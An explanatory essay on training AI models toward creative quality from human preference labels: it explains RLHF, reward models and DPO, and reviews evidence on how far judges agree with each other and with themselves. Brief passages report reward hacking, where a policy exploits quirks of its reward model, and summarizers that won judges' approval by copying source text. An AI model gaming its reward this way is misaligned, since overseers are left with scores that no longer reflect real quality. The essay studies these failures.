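# Training AI toward open-ended quality when human judgments of quality are unstable

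## What does it mean to train a system toward quality that cannot be checked?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, acquire most of their knowledge by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. An assistant model answers the same prompt in two sentences. Developers call the training that turns a base model into an assistant post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring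 outputs more likely.

Much then depends on where the score comes from. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short program can compare the model's answer with the right one. For code, the developer runs tests, and for a formal proof, a proof checker accepts or rejects every step. *StoryAlign* (2026), a study of story writing, attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming to rewards like these, which use fixed rules to mark an answer as either correct or incorrect.

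A short story has no such checker. In February 2025 Lambert asked two chat assistants for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. In one poem, the fish chases sunlight while an ocean grows in her heart; the other plays on the joke about a three-second memory. Lambert asks which is better, and compares that question with "Who is the president of the United States?" A program could confirm that each poem is short and mentions a goldfish, but those checks would barely help decide which is better. Open-ended quality here means how good a piece of work is when many different answers can be good and no procedure can certify any of them as correct.

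When quality cannot be checked, training usually relies on people's opinions instead. Anyone can correct a wrong mark on a mathematics answer by redoing the sum, but a reader's judgment of a poem can only be compared with other readers' judgments. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) concludes that such rewards can be no better than the people who supply them, so preferences from non-experts cannot certify expert writing.

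### From two outputs to a trained policy

The method is older than ChatGPT. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out to apply reinforcement learning to "complex tasks defined only by human judgment", including a small creative writing task. A version of the GPT-2 language model received a few dozen words from a book and wrote a continuation of 24 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Judges saw four continuations and picked the one with the most positive feeling or, in a second version of the task, the most vivid description. Training on about 5,000 such choices was enough for people to prefer the new model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

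Most later work uses pairs of outputs. Given a prompt $x$, such as a request for a 500-word ghost story, the policy, which is the language model under training, writes two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$. These differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A judge reads both and chooses one. The choice is stored as a preference label, which records which output won but not why. Developers ask for comparisons because people are better at them than at giving marks out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues found early on that their judges could not give consistent fine-grained scores. A label is also purely relative, and Lambert points out that the winner may be only the less bad of two bad outputs.

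Labels from people are slow and cost a dollar or more each, far too much for the huge number of outputs that reinforcement learning has to score. So developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judges' choices. They usually build it from a copy of the language model, adding a small final layer that turns any prompt and output into a single number, the score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption about how judges choose, and the standard one is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

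$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers the first output. It depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%, and adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen output and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss for a single label, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

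$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen story one point above the other story, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen story one point below, which leads to a larger correction.

The formula has no term for the judge. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) observes that the method treats judges as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Two people with firm and opposite tastes therefore look the same in the data as one person who cannot decide.

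In the last step the policy writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy toward whatever scores well. If nothing else constrained it, the policy could drift into strange text that happens to score highly, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

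The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each output sampled from the policy, we divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the starting model.

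Ziegler and colleagues asked their judges only about style and relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. The penalty also keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add that it preserves variety, since without it a policy could end up giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

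How much protection it gives depends on $\beta$, and the arithmetic is worth seeing. The policy that exactly maximizes the expression above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model would write two ghost stories equally often and one scores a single point higher, the ideal policy with $\beta = 1$ writes the higher-scoring story 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes it about 22,000 times as often. Yet by the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point gap means that 27% of verdicts would favor the lower-scoring story. Halpern and colleagues, whose $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here, warn that a minor error in the learned scores can cause a large shift in what the model writes. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, but the effect is in the same direction.

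*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still starts from the same loss and penalty, although commercial developers now add many other stages of training.

Two common variants change who or what does the work. Direct preference optimization, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model. Their starting point is the formula for the ideal policy, which they solve for the score. Up to a term that is the same for every output to a given prompt, the score equals $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and because Bradley-Terry uses only differences, that extra term cancels. Substituting this into the loss gives

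$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Developers can minimize this loss directly on the labels, which raises the probability of chosen outputs relative to rejected ones. The method still depends on the labels, the Bradley-Terry assumption and $\beta$, so any problems with the labels carry over.

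The other variant replaces the person with an AI judge, a language model that reads the two outputs, often alongside a written principle or a list of criteria, and picks the better one. Lambert puts the price at under a cent per verdict. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more systematically biased. An AI judge is therefore more consistent, but its verdicts can still be wrong.

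### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure of whether judges agree is the share of cases in which they give the same verdict. It flatters them, because two people tossing coins would match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Suppose two readers compare pairs of stories, and each picks the left-hand story half the time. By chance, they would both pick left on a quarter of pairs and both pick right on another quarter, so chance agreement $P_e$ is 0.5. If they agree on 70% of pairs, kappa is $(0.70 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40$. If they agree on 54%, kappa is 0.08, which is barely better than chance.

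*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had people compare passages by expert writers with passages by AI. The 28 readers with training from Master of Fine Arts programs in writing agreed with one another about writing quality more than the 516 college-educated general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison. When Ziegler and colleagues tested themselves on some of their own four-way choices, they agreed about 60% of the time, which sounds worse than 70%. But chance agreement among four options is only 25%, so the corresponding kappa is about 0.47. Kappa can also mislead when one verdict is rare. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), two people coded the reasons judges gave for their literary verdicts. On rarely cited reasons, they agreed 71 to 74% of the time, but kappa was only 0.27 to 0.34.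 Most of their matches were joint reports that the reason was absent, which the formula treats as largely due to chance. Converting between raw agreement and kappa, as in the example of the two readers, is therefore safe only when the choices are balanced.

A kappa score depends on the items being compared as well as on the judges. In *STORYTELLER* (2025), human judges compared stories from a plot-planning system with stories from rival systems, and their kappa was 0.58 to 0.73 on several of the comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% when one was written by a person and the other by a weak model. Judges agree more easily when the difference in quality is large, but many training pairs come from a single policy, where the differences are small.

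### Three ways a verdict can be unstable

Disagreement between judges is the easiest instability to see, and it occurs outside fiction too. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), people who judged pairs of chat responses matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time. Agreement also falls as the question gets broader. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.74 for two people deciding whether a line of improvised dialogue accepts and builds on the previous one, and an average of 0.17 across 48 studies for reviewers judging whole manuscripts.

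A low kappa can have more than one cause, though. The general readers' 0.08 could mean that they all have firm but different tastes, or that they choose almost at random. Telling these apart requires asking the same person twice, which measures instability within one judge. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of assistant responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, a plausible pattern, though with so few comparisons it could be chance. The responses were personalized answers to everyday queries, so the result is limited as direct evidence about stories, but it does show that a preference label can fail to predict the same person's next choice.

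The remaining instability arises because judges often know what earlier judges decided. On a website with visible votes, a story that happens to win early praise may draw more readers, and friendlier ones, while the same story may sink if its first readers happen to dislike it. The outcome is path-dependent, meaning that the same works could have ended up in a different order. Collecting more votes on that website does not reveal the problem, because each new voter sees the existing tally. Researchers need several separate runs of the same process to detect it. Judges who confer are also no longer independent, even when no votes are displayed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Discussion may well have corrected real mistakes, but that figure does not measure agreement among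 people who judge alone.

### Three senses of "target"

The "target" of such a system's training can mean the preferences recorded in the labels, what the reward model scores, or the goal the policy learns. These can differ, but the common phrases "trained toward quality" and "trained toward human preferences" don't distinguish them.

The labels record the choices particular people made between particular pairs, including choices made by shortcut. In a second group of tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize articles, and the models became what they call "smart copiers", mostly copying whole sentences from the source. The instructions told judges to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and some judges seem to have treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Judged by the labels, the models did very well, even beating summaries written by people.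 Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of success shows that the models fit the judges' verdicts, but leaves open whether those verdicts capture what anyone cares about.

A reward model learns from a few thousand comparisons but assigns a score to every possible text. Halpern and colleagues note that it must therefore generalize to new outputs, new prompts and people who were never asked. Some of these generalizations fail even when the judges stay the same. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a collection of preference labels in half, trained a reward model on each half and then trained a policy against one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score were no longer matched by gains in the other's. The policy had begun to exploit peculiarities of one reward model. This is a mild case of reward hacking,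 which means raising the measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

The policy pursues whatever training has disposed it to pursue, which depends on the starting model and on $\beta$ as well as on the scores. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model with desirable properties need not produce a policy that shares them. The policy's disposition is also harder to observe than labels or scores. A policy that reliably writes ghost stories people like may be disposed to write good ghost stories, or to write whatever its judges will approve. The two dispositions produce the same text and earn the same reward on every prompt where good stories are the ones that win approval.

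## How far do people agree about creative quality?

Psychologists who study the appeal of faces and paintings usually have every judge rate everything again, often a week later, to distinguish people with firm but different tastes from people who choose almost at random.

### Shared taste, private taste and error

Suppose a group of people rate a hundred paintings from 1 to 7 and then repeat the exercise. We can write the rating that judge $j$ gives painting $i$ in session $t$ as

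$$y_{ijt} = \mu + w_i + b_j + p_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the ratings, and $w_i$ is how far painting $i$ stands above or below that average across all judges. The term $b_j$ is how generously judge $j$ rates overall, since one judge may rate everything a point higher than others do. The term $p_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s lasting response to painting $i$, and $e_{ijt}$ is the part of the rating that changes from one session to the next. The variance of each term measures how much it contributes to the spread of the ratings. Shared taste is the variance of $w$, private taste is the variance of $p$, and error is the variance of $e$. Separating private taste from error requires judges to rate the same painting more than once, because a single 6 for an unpopular painting could mean that the judge loves it or that she clicked carelessly.

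In 2006 the psychologist Hönekopp turned these variances into a single number, the beholder index, which is the private share of stable taste. It has two versions:

$$bi_1 = \frac{V_p}{V_p + V_w} \qquad\qquad bi_2 = \frac{V_p + V_b}{V_p + V_w + V_b}$$

An index of 0 means that everyone's stable preferences coincide, and 1 means that they have nothing in common. The versions of the index differ in whether they count a judge's generosity with ratings as part of taste. Someone who rates every painting two points below the average may dislike paintings, or may just use the scale differently. Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020) suspect in *Warm, lively, rough?* that the right value lies between the two versions. For preference labels, $bi_1$ is the better guide, because a judge's generosity raises the ratings of both works in a pair equally and cancels out.

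Neither version of the index includes error, so an index of 0.75 means that private taste makes up three quarters of the repeatable differences, but a smaller share of all the differences. The index also depends on which works the judges see. If the works are all about equally good, shared taste accounts for less of the difference in judgments, and the index rises. It would therefore tend to be high for stories written by a single policy.

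### Faces, paintings and voices

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to 95 young women, most of them psychology students in Vienna. Each rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces, then returned a week later to rate them again. The researchers had chosen both sets to include well-liked and little-liked examples, so that a lack of variety would not exaggerate private taste. About half the women followed their own taste, with these results:

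| | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste (work) | 15.9% of variance | 44.7% |
| Private taste (judge by work) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Generosity (judge) | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Beholder index, $bi_1$ | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Beholder index, $bi_2$ | 0.79 | 0.44 |

Small session effects account for the rest. For paintings, private taste was almost three times as large as shared taste and about twice as large as the error, so most of the disagreement came from stable preferences. For faces, shared taste was larger than private taste.

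The other women had to rate each picture as they thought people in general would. Their average ratings correlated with those of the women who followed their own taste at 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for paintings. Leder and colleagues infer that people have only a weak idea of what others like in abstract art. They warn that no good statistical test exists for comparing two beholder indices, although their result for faces is close to what Hönekopp had found for women rating men.

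Abstract art, such as a Jackson Pollock painting, could be an extreme case of disagreement because viewers have to supply most of the meaning. People might agree more about fiction, since readers of a story have the same characters and events in front of them, but recognizable content does not guarantee agreement. In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) compared faces, landscapes, the exteriors and interiors of buildings, and artworks, with different people judging each category. They found a high proportion of shared taste for faces and landscapes, and strong individual differences for buildings and art. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors. They agreed more about the landscapes, but each person's judgments of the buildings were just as consistent, so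 carelessness does not explain the gap.

The pattern also held when the researchers measured effort. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018) reports that participants could press keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen longer, and that they again agreed most about faces, then landscapes. Vessel tentatively suggests that people come to value similar features in faces and landscapes because judging them has consequences in daily life. For most people, judging a painting has no such practical consequences.

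*Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) reanalysed Vessel's data by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. The typical correlation was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, about 0.4 for buildings and 0.31 for art. These figures overstate how well individuals agree with each other, because averaging removes most of each person's quirks. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022), a review of the field, puts agreement between observers at 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art.

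In the 2024 study of voices, 22 highly trained Brazilian singers performed three melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and also spoke the words as if to adults and as if to a baby. Sixty-two people in Frankfurt rated all 330 recordings twice. Private taste outweighed shared taste in all five styles. The first version of the beholder index was 0.61 for both lullabies and opera, 0.74 for pop, 0.59 for speech to a baby and 0.75 for speech to adults.

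Bruder and colleagues predicted that listeners would agree most about lullabies, which are close to universal, and least about opera, but listeners agreed as much about opera as about lullabies. The researchers suspect that the many opera lovers in their sample had similar ideas of good operatic singing, though the differences between fans and others were not statistically significant. The relatively high agreement about baby talk seems to have come from shared dislike, and some listeners called it annoying. Every singer was highly trained, so listeners heard no really bad singing that they could agree on, which probably raised the index. Measurement error was also large, with a listener's two sets of ratings correlating at only 0.49 on average.

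Art expertise made little difference to how much people agreed in a study by Specker and colleagues. Fifty art history students and 50 psychology students rated three abstract artworks, and lines and colors taken from them, on 14 scales. Both groups agreed on whether a whole artwork was warm or cold, heavy or light, and happy or sad, but not on the other 11 scales, and agreement on liking was especially low. Three similar artworks are a narrow test, but the result suggests that people can describe a work in the same terms and still disagree about whether it is good.

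### Expert panels

Research on creativity seems to show the opposite. In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the consensual assessment technique, which treats a product as creative to the extent that suitable judges agree that it is. Participants all make the same kind of thing, such as a collage or a short poem. Judges who know the field then work alone to rate how creative each piece is compared with the others. They get no rubric and don't have to defend their ratings. Jeffries (2012) explains in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that agreement replaces explicit criteria, so the judges may not know why one product is more creative than another.

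Agreement appears to be high. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) reports that panels rating poems, stories and collages typically reach reliabilities above 0.70, and often in the 0.90s. Reliability here estimates how closely a panel's average ratings would match those of another panel of the same size and kind, with 1 being a perfect match.

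Some of the conflict with the studies of paintings may come from the question people were asked. Amabile's judges rate how creative a poem is, and a person can find a poem inventive without enjoying it. But much of the conflict disappears once we separate the reliability of an average rating from the agreement between two people.

Averaging the ratings of $n$ independent judges leaves the shared variance $V_w$ untouched and divides the private variance and the error by $n$. The reliability of the average is therefore

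$$R_n = \frac{V_w}{V_w + (V_p + V_e)/n} = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{V_w}{V_w + V_p + V_e}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two judges. The expression in terms of $n$ and $\rho$ is the Spearman-Brown formula. If two judges correlate at 0.2, which is weak agreement, the average of ten has a reliability of $2/2.8$, or 0.71. With fifty judges it is 0.93.

The Vienna data fit the formula. Putting the variances for paintings into the expression for $\rho$ gives 0.19, and Leder and colleagues report that pairs of judges correlated at 0.19 to 0.21. With about 47 women in each group, the formula gives a reliability of 0.92, which matches the reported figure. By the standards of creativity studies, these ratings would therefore show excellent agreement, even though their beholder index was 0.74. Reliabilities in the voice study were also high, from 0.90 to 0.95.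 Bruder and colleagues consider this statistic, Cronbach's alpha, an inadequate measure of agreement because it rises with the number of judges.

*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (Brielmann and Pelli, 2019) shows the same combination on a larger scale. In this study of beauty, 757 people each rated about a quarter of 900 photographs. The average ratings from two random halves of the judges correlated at 0.976, while two individuals correlated at about 0.40. Brielmann and Pelli attribute 19% of the variance to shared taste, 58% to private taste and 23% to error, but they calculate these shares by squaring the correlations. In the model used here, the correlation between two judges is already the shared proportion. Shared taste would then be nearer 40%, and the stable part of people's judgments would be split about evenly between shared and private taste.

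The formula can also be used to estimate how well a panel's members agree from the panel's reliability. Kaufman and colleagues had ten published poets and 106 college students rate 205 haiku-like poems about science fiction. The students' average ratings had a higher reliability than the poets', 0.94 against 0.83, but only because there were so many students. Adjusted to panels of ten, the reliability was 0.58 for the students and about 0.80 for the poets. These figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 between two poets and 0.12 between two students. The poets therefore agreed with each other more than the students did, but one poet's ratings were still a poor guide to another's.

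The averages of the two panels correlated at only 0.22. Noise cannot be the main reason, because averages this reliable would correlate at almost 0.9 if both groups had the same underlying taste. The disagreement was milder in Amabile's early work, where three groups judged collages made by 22 girls. Artists' ratings correlated at 0.65 with art teachers' and at 0.44 with psychologists'. High reliability means that more judges of the same kind would give a similar average, but a different kind of judge may rank the works quite differently. Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, call the technique a "gold standard" of creativity research but point out that its reliability depends on procedural choices, such as the number of judges.

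### What an average leaves out

Suppose half of a large population rates a ghost story 7 and the other half rates it 1, while everyone rates a second story 4. Both stories average 4, and any large panel drawn from that population will get about the same result. The first story's average is therefore stable, even though nobody gave that story a 4.

The loss is also visible when judges choose between two works. If ratings follow a normal distribution, two judges whose ratings correlate at $\rho$ will prefer the same work from a random pair with probability

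$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

Two judges whose ratings correlate at 0.2 agree on 56% of pairs, a kappa of 0.13. The correlation of 0.12 implied for the students who judged poems gives a kappa of 0.08, which happens to match the figure for general readers comparing expert and AI prose. Averaging over an unlimited number of judges would give a reliability of 1, but if any two judges correlate at 0.2, each correlates with that average at only $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.45. The average would then predict a given judge's choice about 65% of the time. Collecting more ratings cannot raise that figure, because the rest of the judge's choice depends on private taste and error.

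### Two committees, the same papers

Scientific peer review is a useful comparison from outside the arts. Reviewers are specialists, they explain their reasons in writing, and part of what they assess, such as whether a proof is correct, can be checked. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the 2014 experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same 166 papers. Both accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed about 37.5%. People were alarmed that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted.

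*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment on the 2021 submissions, by which time the conference had grown more than fivefold. The two committees made opposite recommendations on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, compared with 35.1% for random decisions. The 882 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, which count as agreement; without them the rate is 27%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

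The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One recommended 29 papers for special presentation and the other 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. They also considered things like broad interest when choosing, but the small overlap suggests that picking the best from a set of good papers is harder than removing the weak ones.

Some of the conflict was mild. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the responses, the senior reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by the original decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. The design may also have exaggerated the differences a little, because some authors replied only to the more favorable set of reviews.

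Cortes and Lawrence split the 2014 reviewers' scores much as the psychologists split ratings of paintings. After removing each reviewer's overall generosity, they attribute about half of the remaining variance to the paper and half to the individual reviewer's opinion. But each reviewer scored a paper only once, so the reviewer's half mixes personal taste with error. Agreement between committees also looks weaker than this split implies. If two reviewers correlate at 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.75 between the averages of two groups of three. The observed correlation between committees was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers of the same paper discussed it, which would make their scores more alike than those of independent reviewers.

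Higher agreement would not by itself have meant better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that agree perfectly because both choose papers by counting references, which is a bad reason. They also see some value in inconsistent errors, since consistent errors could shut out the same kind of paper every time. Seven years later they compared the 2014 scores with citations, an imperfect measure of a paper's influence. Rejected papers they could trace tended to have more citations if their scores were higher, but the correlation for the 414 accepted papers in the comparison was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

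## Does the same person give the same verdict twice?

Unlike psychologists who study taste, developers who collect preference labels seldom ask anyone the same question twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) could not use the most popular collections of labels because the same person had rarely rated the same output twice. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training from preference labels described earlier.) Much of the evidence on whether people repeat their verdicts therefore comes from outside AI.

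### Wine, films and video clips

Robert Hodgson, a winery owner and retired professor, tested whether judges at a major American wine competition rated the same wine consistently, and published the results in 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted 30 samples, in which some wines appeared three times, poured from the same bottle. Hodgson tested 65 to 70 judges a year for four years. Only about 10% of them kept the identical samples within a single medal category. Another 10% sometimes gave one glass a bronze and another glass of the same wine a gold. The judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked.

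The identical glasses were in the same series, so a lasting change of taste cannot explain the difference. But tasting 30 wines in a row is tiring, and wineries tend to enter bottles they think deserve a medal, so the judges have to make fine distinctions. A small change in score can also move a wine across a medal boundary.

People seem much more consistent when they rate films. For an early recommendation system, Will Hill and colleagues (1995) asked 22 users to rate the same films again after six weeks, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83. These users already had opinions about films they had seen, presumably including some they loved and some they hated. Even so, by a standard result about measurement error, their inconsistency means that no system's predictions could be expected to correlate with their ratings at more than $\sqrt{0.83}$, or about 0.91.

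Opinions about unfamiliar work can also be fairly stable, at least within a day. Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, showed 50 people 30 half-minute clips of landscapes and dance, then repeated the clips after a break of about 15 minutes. They scored the match between each person's two sets of overall ratings on a scale from −1 (the greatest possible difference) to 1 (a perfect match). The averages for different groups and types of clip ran from 0.66 to 0.73. Half the participants also turned a dial during both viewings to report their enjoyment from moment to moment, and their two recordings correlated at 0.65 for dance and 0.69 for landscapes. Agreement between people was lower. On average, one person's overall ratings correlated with the mean of everyone else's at 0.31 to 0.54.

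*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were very consistent with themselves when rating how similar two AI responses were. Eight people rated pairs from 1 to 5, and each saw three pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the two responses swapped. The judges repeated their exact rating of overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases and of similarity in meaning in 19 of 24, and no rating moved by more than one point. Yet they often disagreed with one another. Their agreement about meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. They may have remembered some of their earlier answers, and similarity is a narrower question than quality. Still, as with the paintings, carelessness alone does not explain the disagreement.

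Film ratings stayed stable over six weeks while wine scores changed within one series, so the time between judgments does not explain the differences between these studies. What people are judging and how close together the alternatives are seem to matter more.

### What 68% self-agreement implies

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that when people repeated comparisons, they matched their own earlier choice 68% of the time. This task is closer to the way developers collect labels. How the result bears on training depends on why people changed their answers.

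Suppose each person has a stable preference on every pair, but any single label misreports it with probability 0.2, independently each time, perhaps because the judge skimmed one of the responses. Two labels match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

Slips of this size would therefore produce the observed self-agreement. A reward model that predicted every one of these stable preferences correctly would still look mediocre, matching only 80% of new labels, because the other 20% are wrong.

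More generally, if a person's self-agreement is $s$, a perfect predictor of the stable preference would match this share of new labels:

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2s - 1}}{2}$$

The 74% self-agreement on strong preferences gives a ceiling of 85%, and the 59% on slight ones gives 71%. The researchers responded by training their reward model only on the strong preferences, 291 of the 821 comparisons, and it predicted 72.8% of them correctly. Discarding close calls leaves cleaner labels. But pairs from a single policy are often close calls, so a developer who did the same for fiction would lose much of the evidence about the comparisons that matter late in training.

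The same 68% could also arise if people have a firm preference on 36% of pairs, which they always report correctly, and toss a coin on the other 64%. Half the coin tosses would match, so self-agreement would be $0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68$. Even the best possible predictor would then match only 68% of new labels, because it could only guess the coin tosses. The 80% ceiling therefore depends on an optimistic reading of the data.

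The distinction also determines whether more labels would help. If the inconsistency comes from slips, the majority of three answers from the same person would match their stable preference 90% of the time. If it comes from coin tosses, those comparisons have no underlying preference for repeated answers to recover. A developer could not tell from a third answer which explanation was right, because under both, all three answers would match 52% of the time. All four answers would match 41% of the time under slips and 44% under coin tosses, and detecting a gap that small would take a great many comparisons.

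With 75 comparisons, the true rate behind the 68% could plausibly be from about 57% to 78%, and the range is probably wider because only ten people took part. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some may have switched to a tie the second time rather than reversed their choice.

### Preferences that form during the question

Besides slips and coin tosses, verdicts may change because people work out a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic described this in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), drawing on experiments he had begun with Sarah Lichtenstein more than two decades earlier. Their participants compared a bet with a high chance of a small win to one with a low chance of a large win. Many chose the safer bet, yet asked a higher price to sell the long shot. A common explanation is that people focus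 more on the size of the prize when naming a price and more on the chance of winning when choosing.

A constructed preference need not be random, since someone asked the same question in the same circumstances may well give the same answer. But part of that answer comes from the circumstances, which complicates the usual argument for collecting comparisons instead of scores. People may well be more consistent when they compare two stories, but they could still choose the one they would have scored lower.

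The political scientist Philip Converse studied American surveys that asked the same people the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, a person's answers in one survey were a poor guide to their answers in the next. Answers given four years apart correlated about as strongly as answers given two years apart, which suggests that people weren't gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded in 1964 that a minority held firm views while many others answered more or less at random. Researchers came to call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant, without having an opinion. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague survey questions. Once he allowed for measurement error, people's opinions looked far more stable.

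Achen's point applies to fiction as well, because "Which story is better?" is a vague question. Readers are otherwise in a stronger position than Converse's respondents, because they have just read both stories. A true non-attitude is most likely when two stories differ only in ways the reader does not care about and she still has to pick a winner. Constructed preferences are probably more common. A reader choosing between a funny ghost story and a frightening one must decide, perhaps for the first time, what she wants from a ghost story, and her answer may depend on what she read just before.

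### Asking for reasons

If people form preferences as they answer, asking them to give reasons could change their answers. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested this with strawberry jam in *Thinking Too Much* (1991). College students tasted five jams that trained tasters at *Consumer Reports* had ranked from best to nearly worst. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the tasters, with an average correlation of 0.55. For students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average was only 0.11. Wilson and Schooler argue that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may have little to do with what they enjoy, and then adjust their ratings to fit them.

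Disagreeing with expert tasters is not necessarily a mistake, but Wilson and colleagues found a similar effect in 1993 when they measured students' satisfaction with their own choices. They let students choose a poster to take home. Students who had to analyze their reasons were more likely to pick a humorous poster over a reproduction of an Impressionist painting, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice than students who had simply picked one. A developer who asks judges to justify every label may therefore get different, possibly worse, labels.

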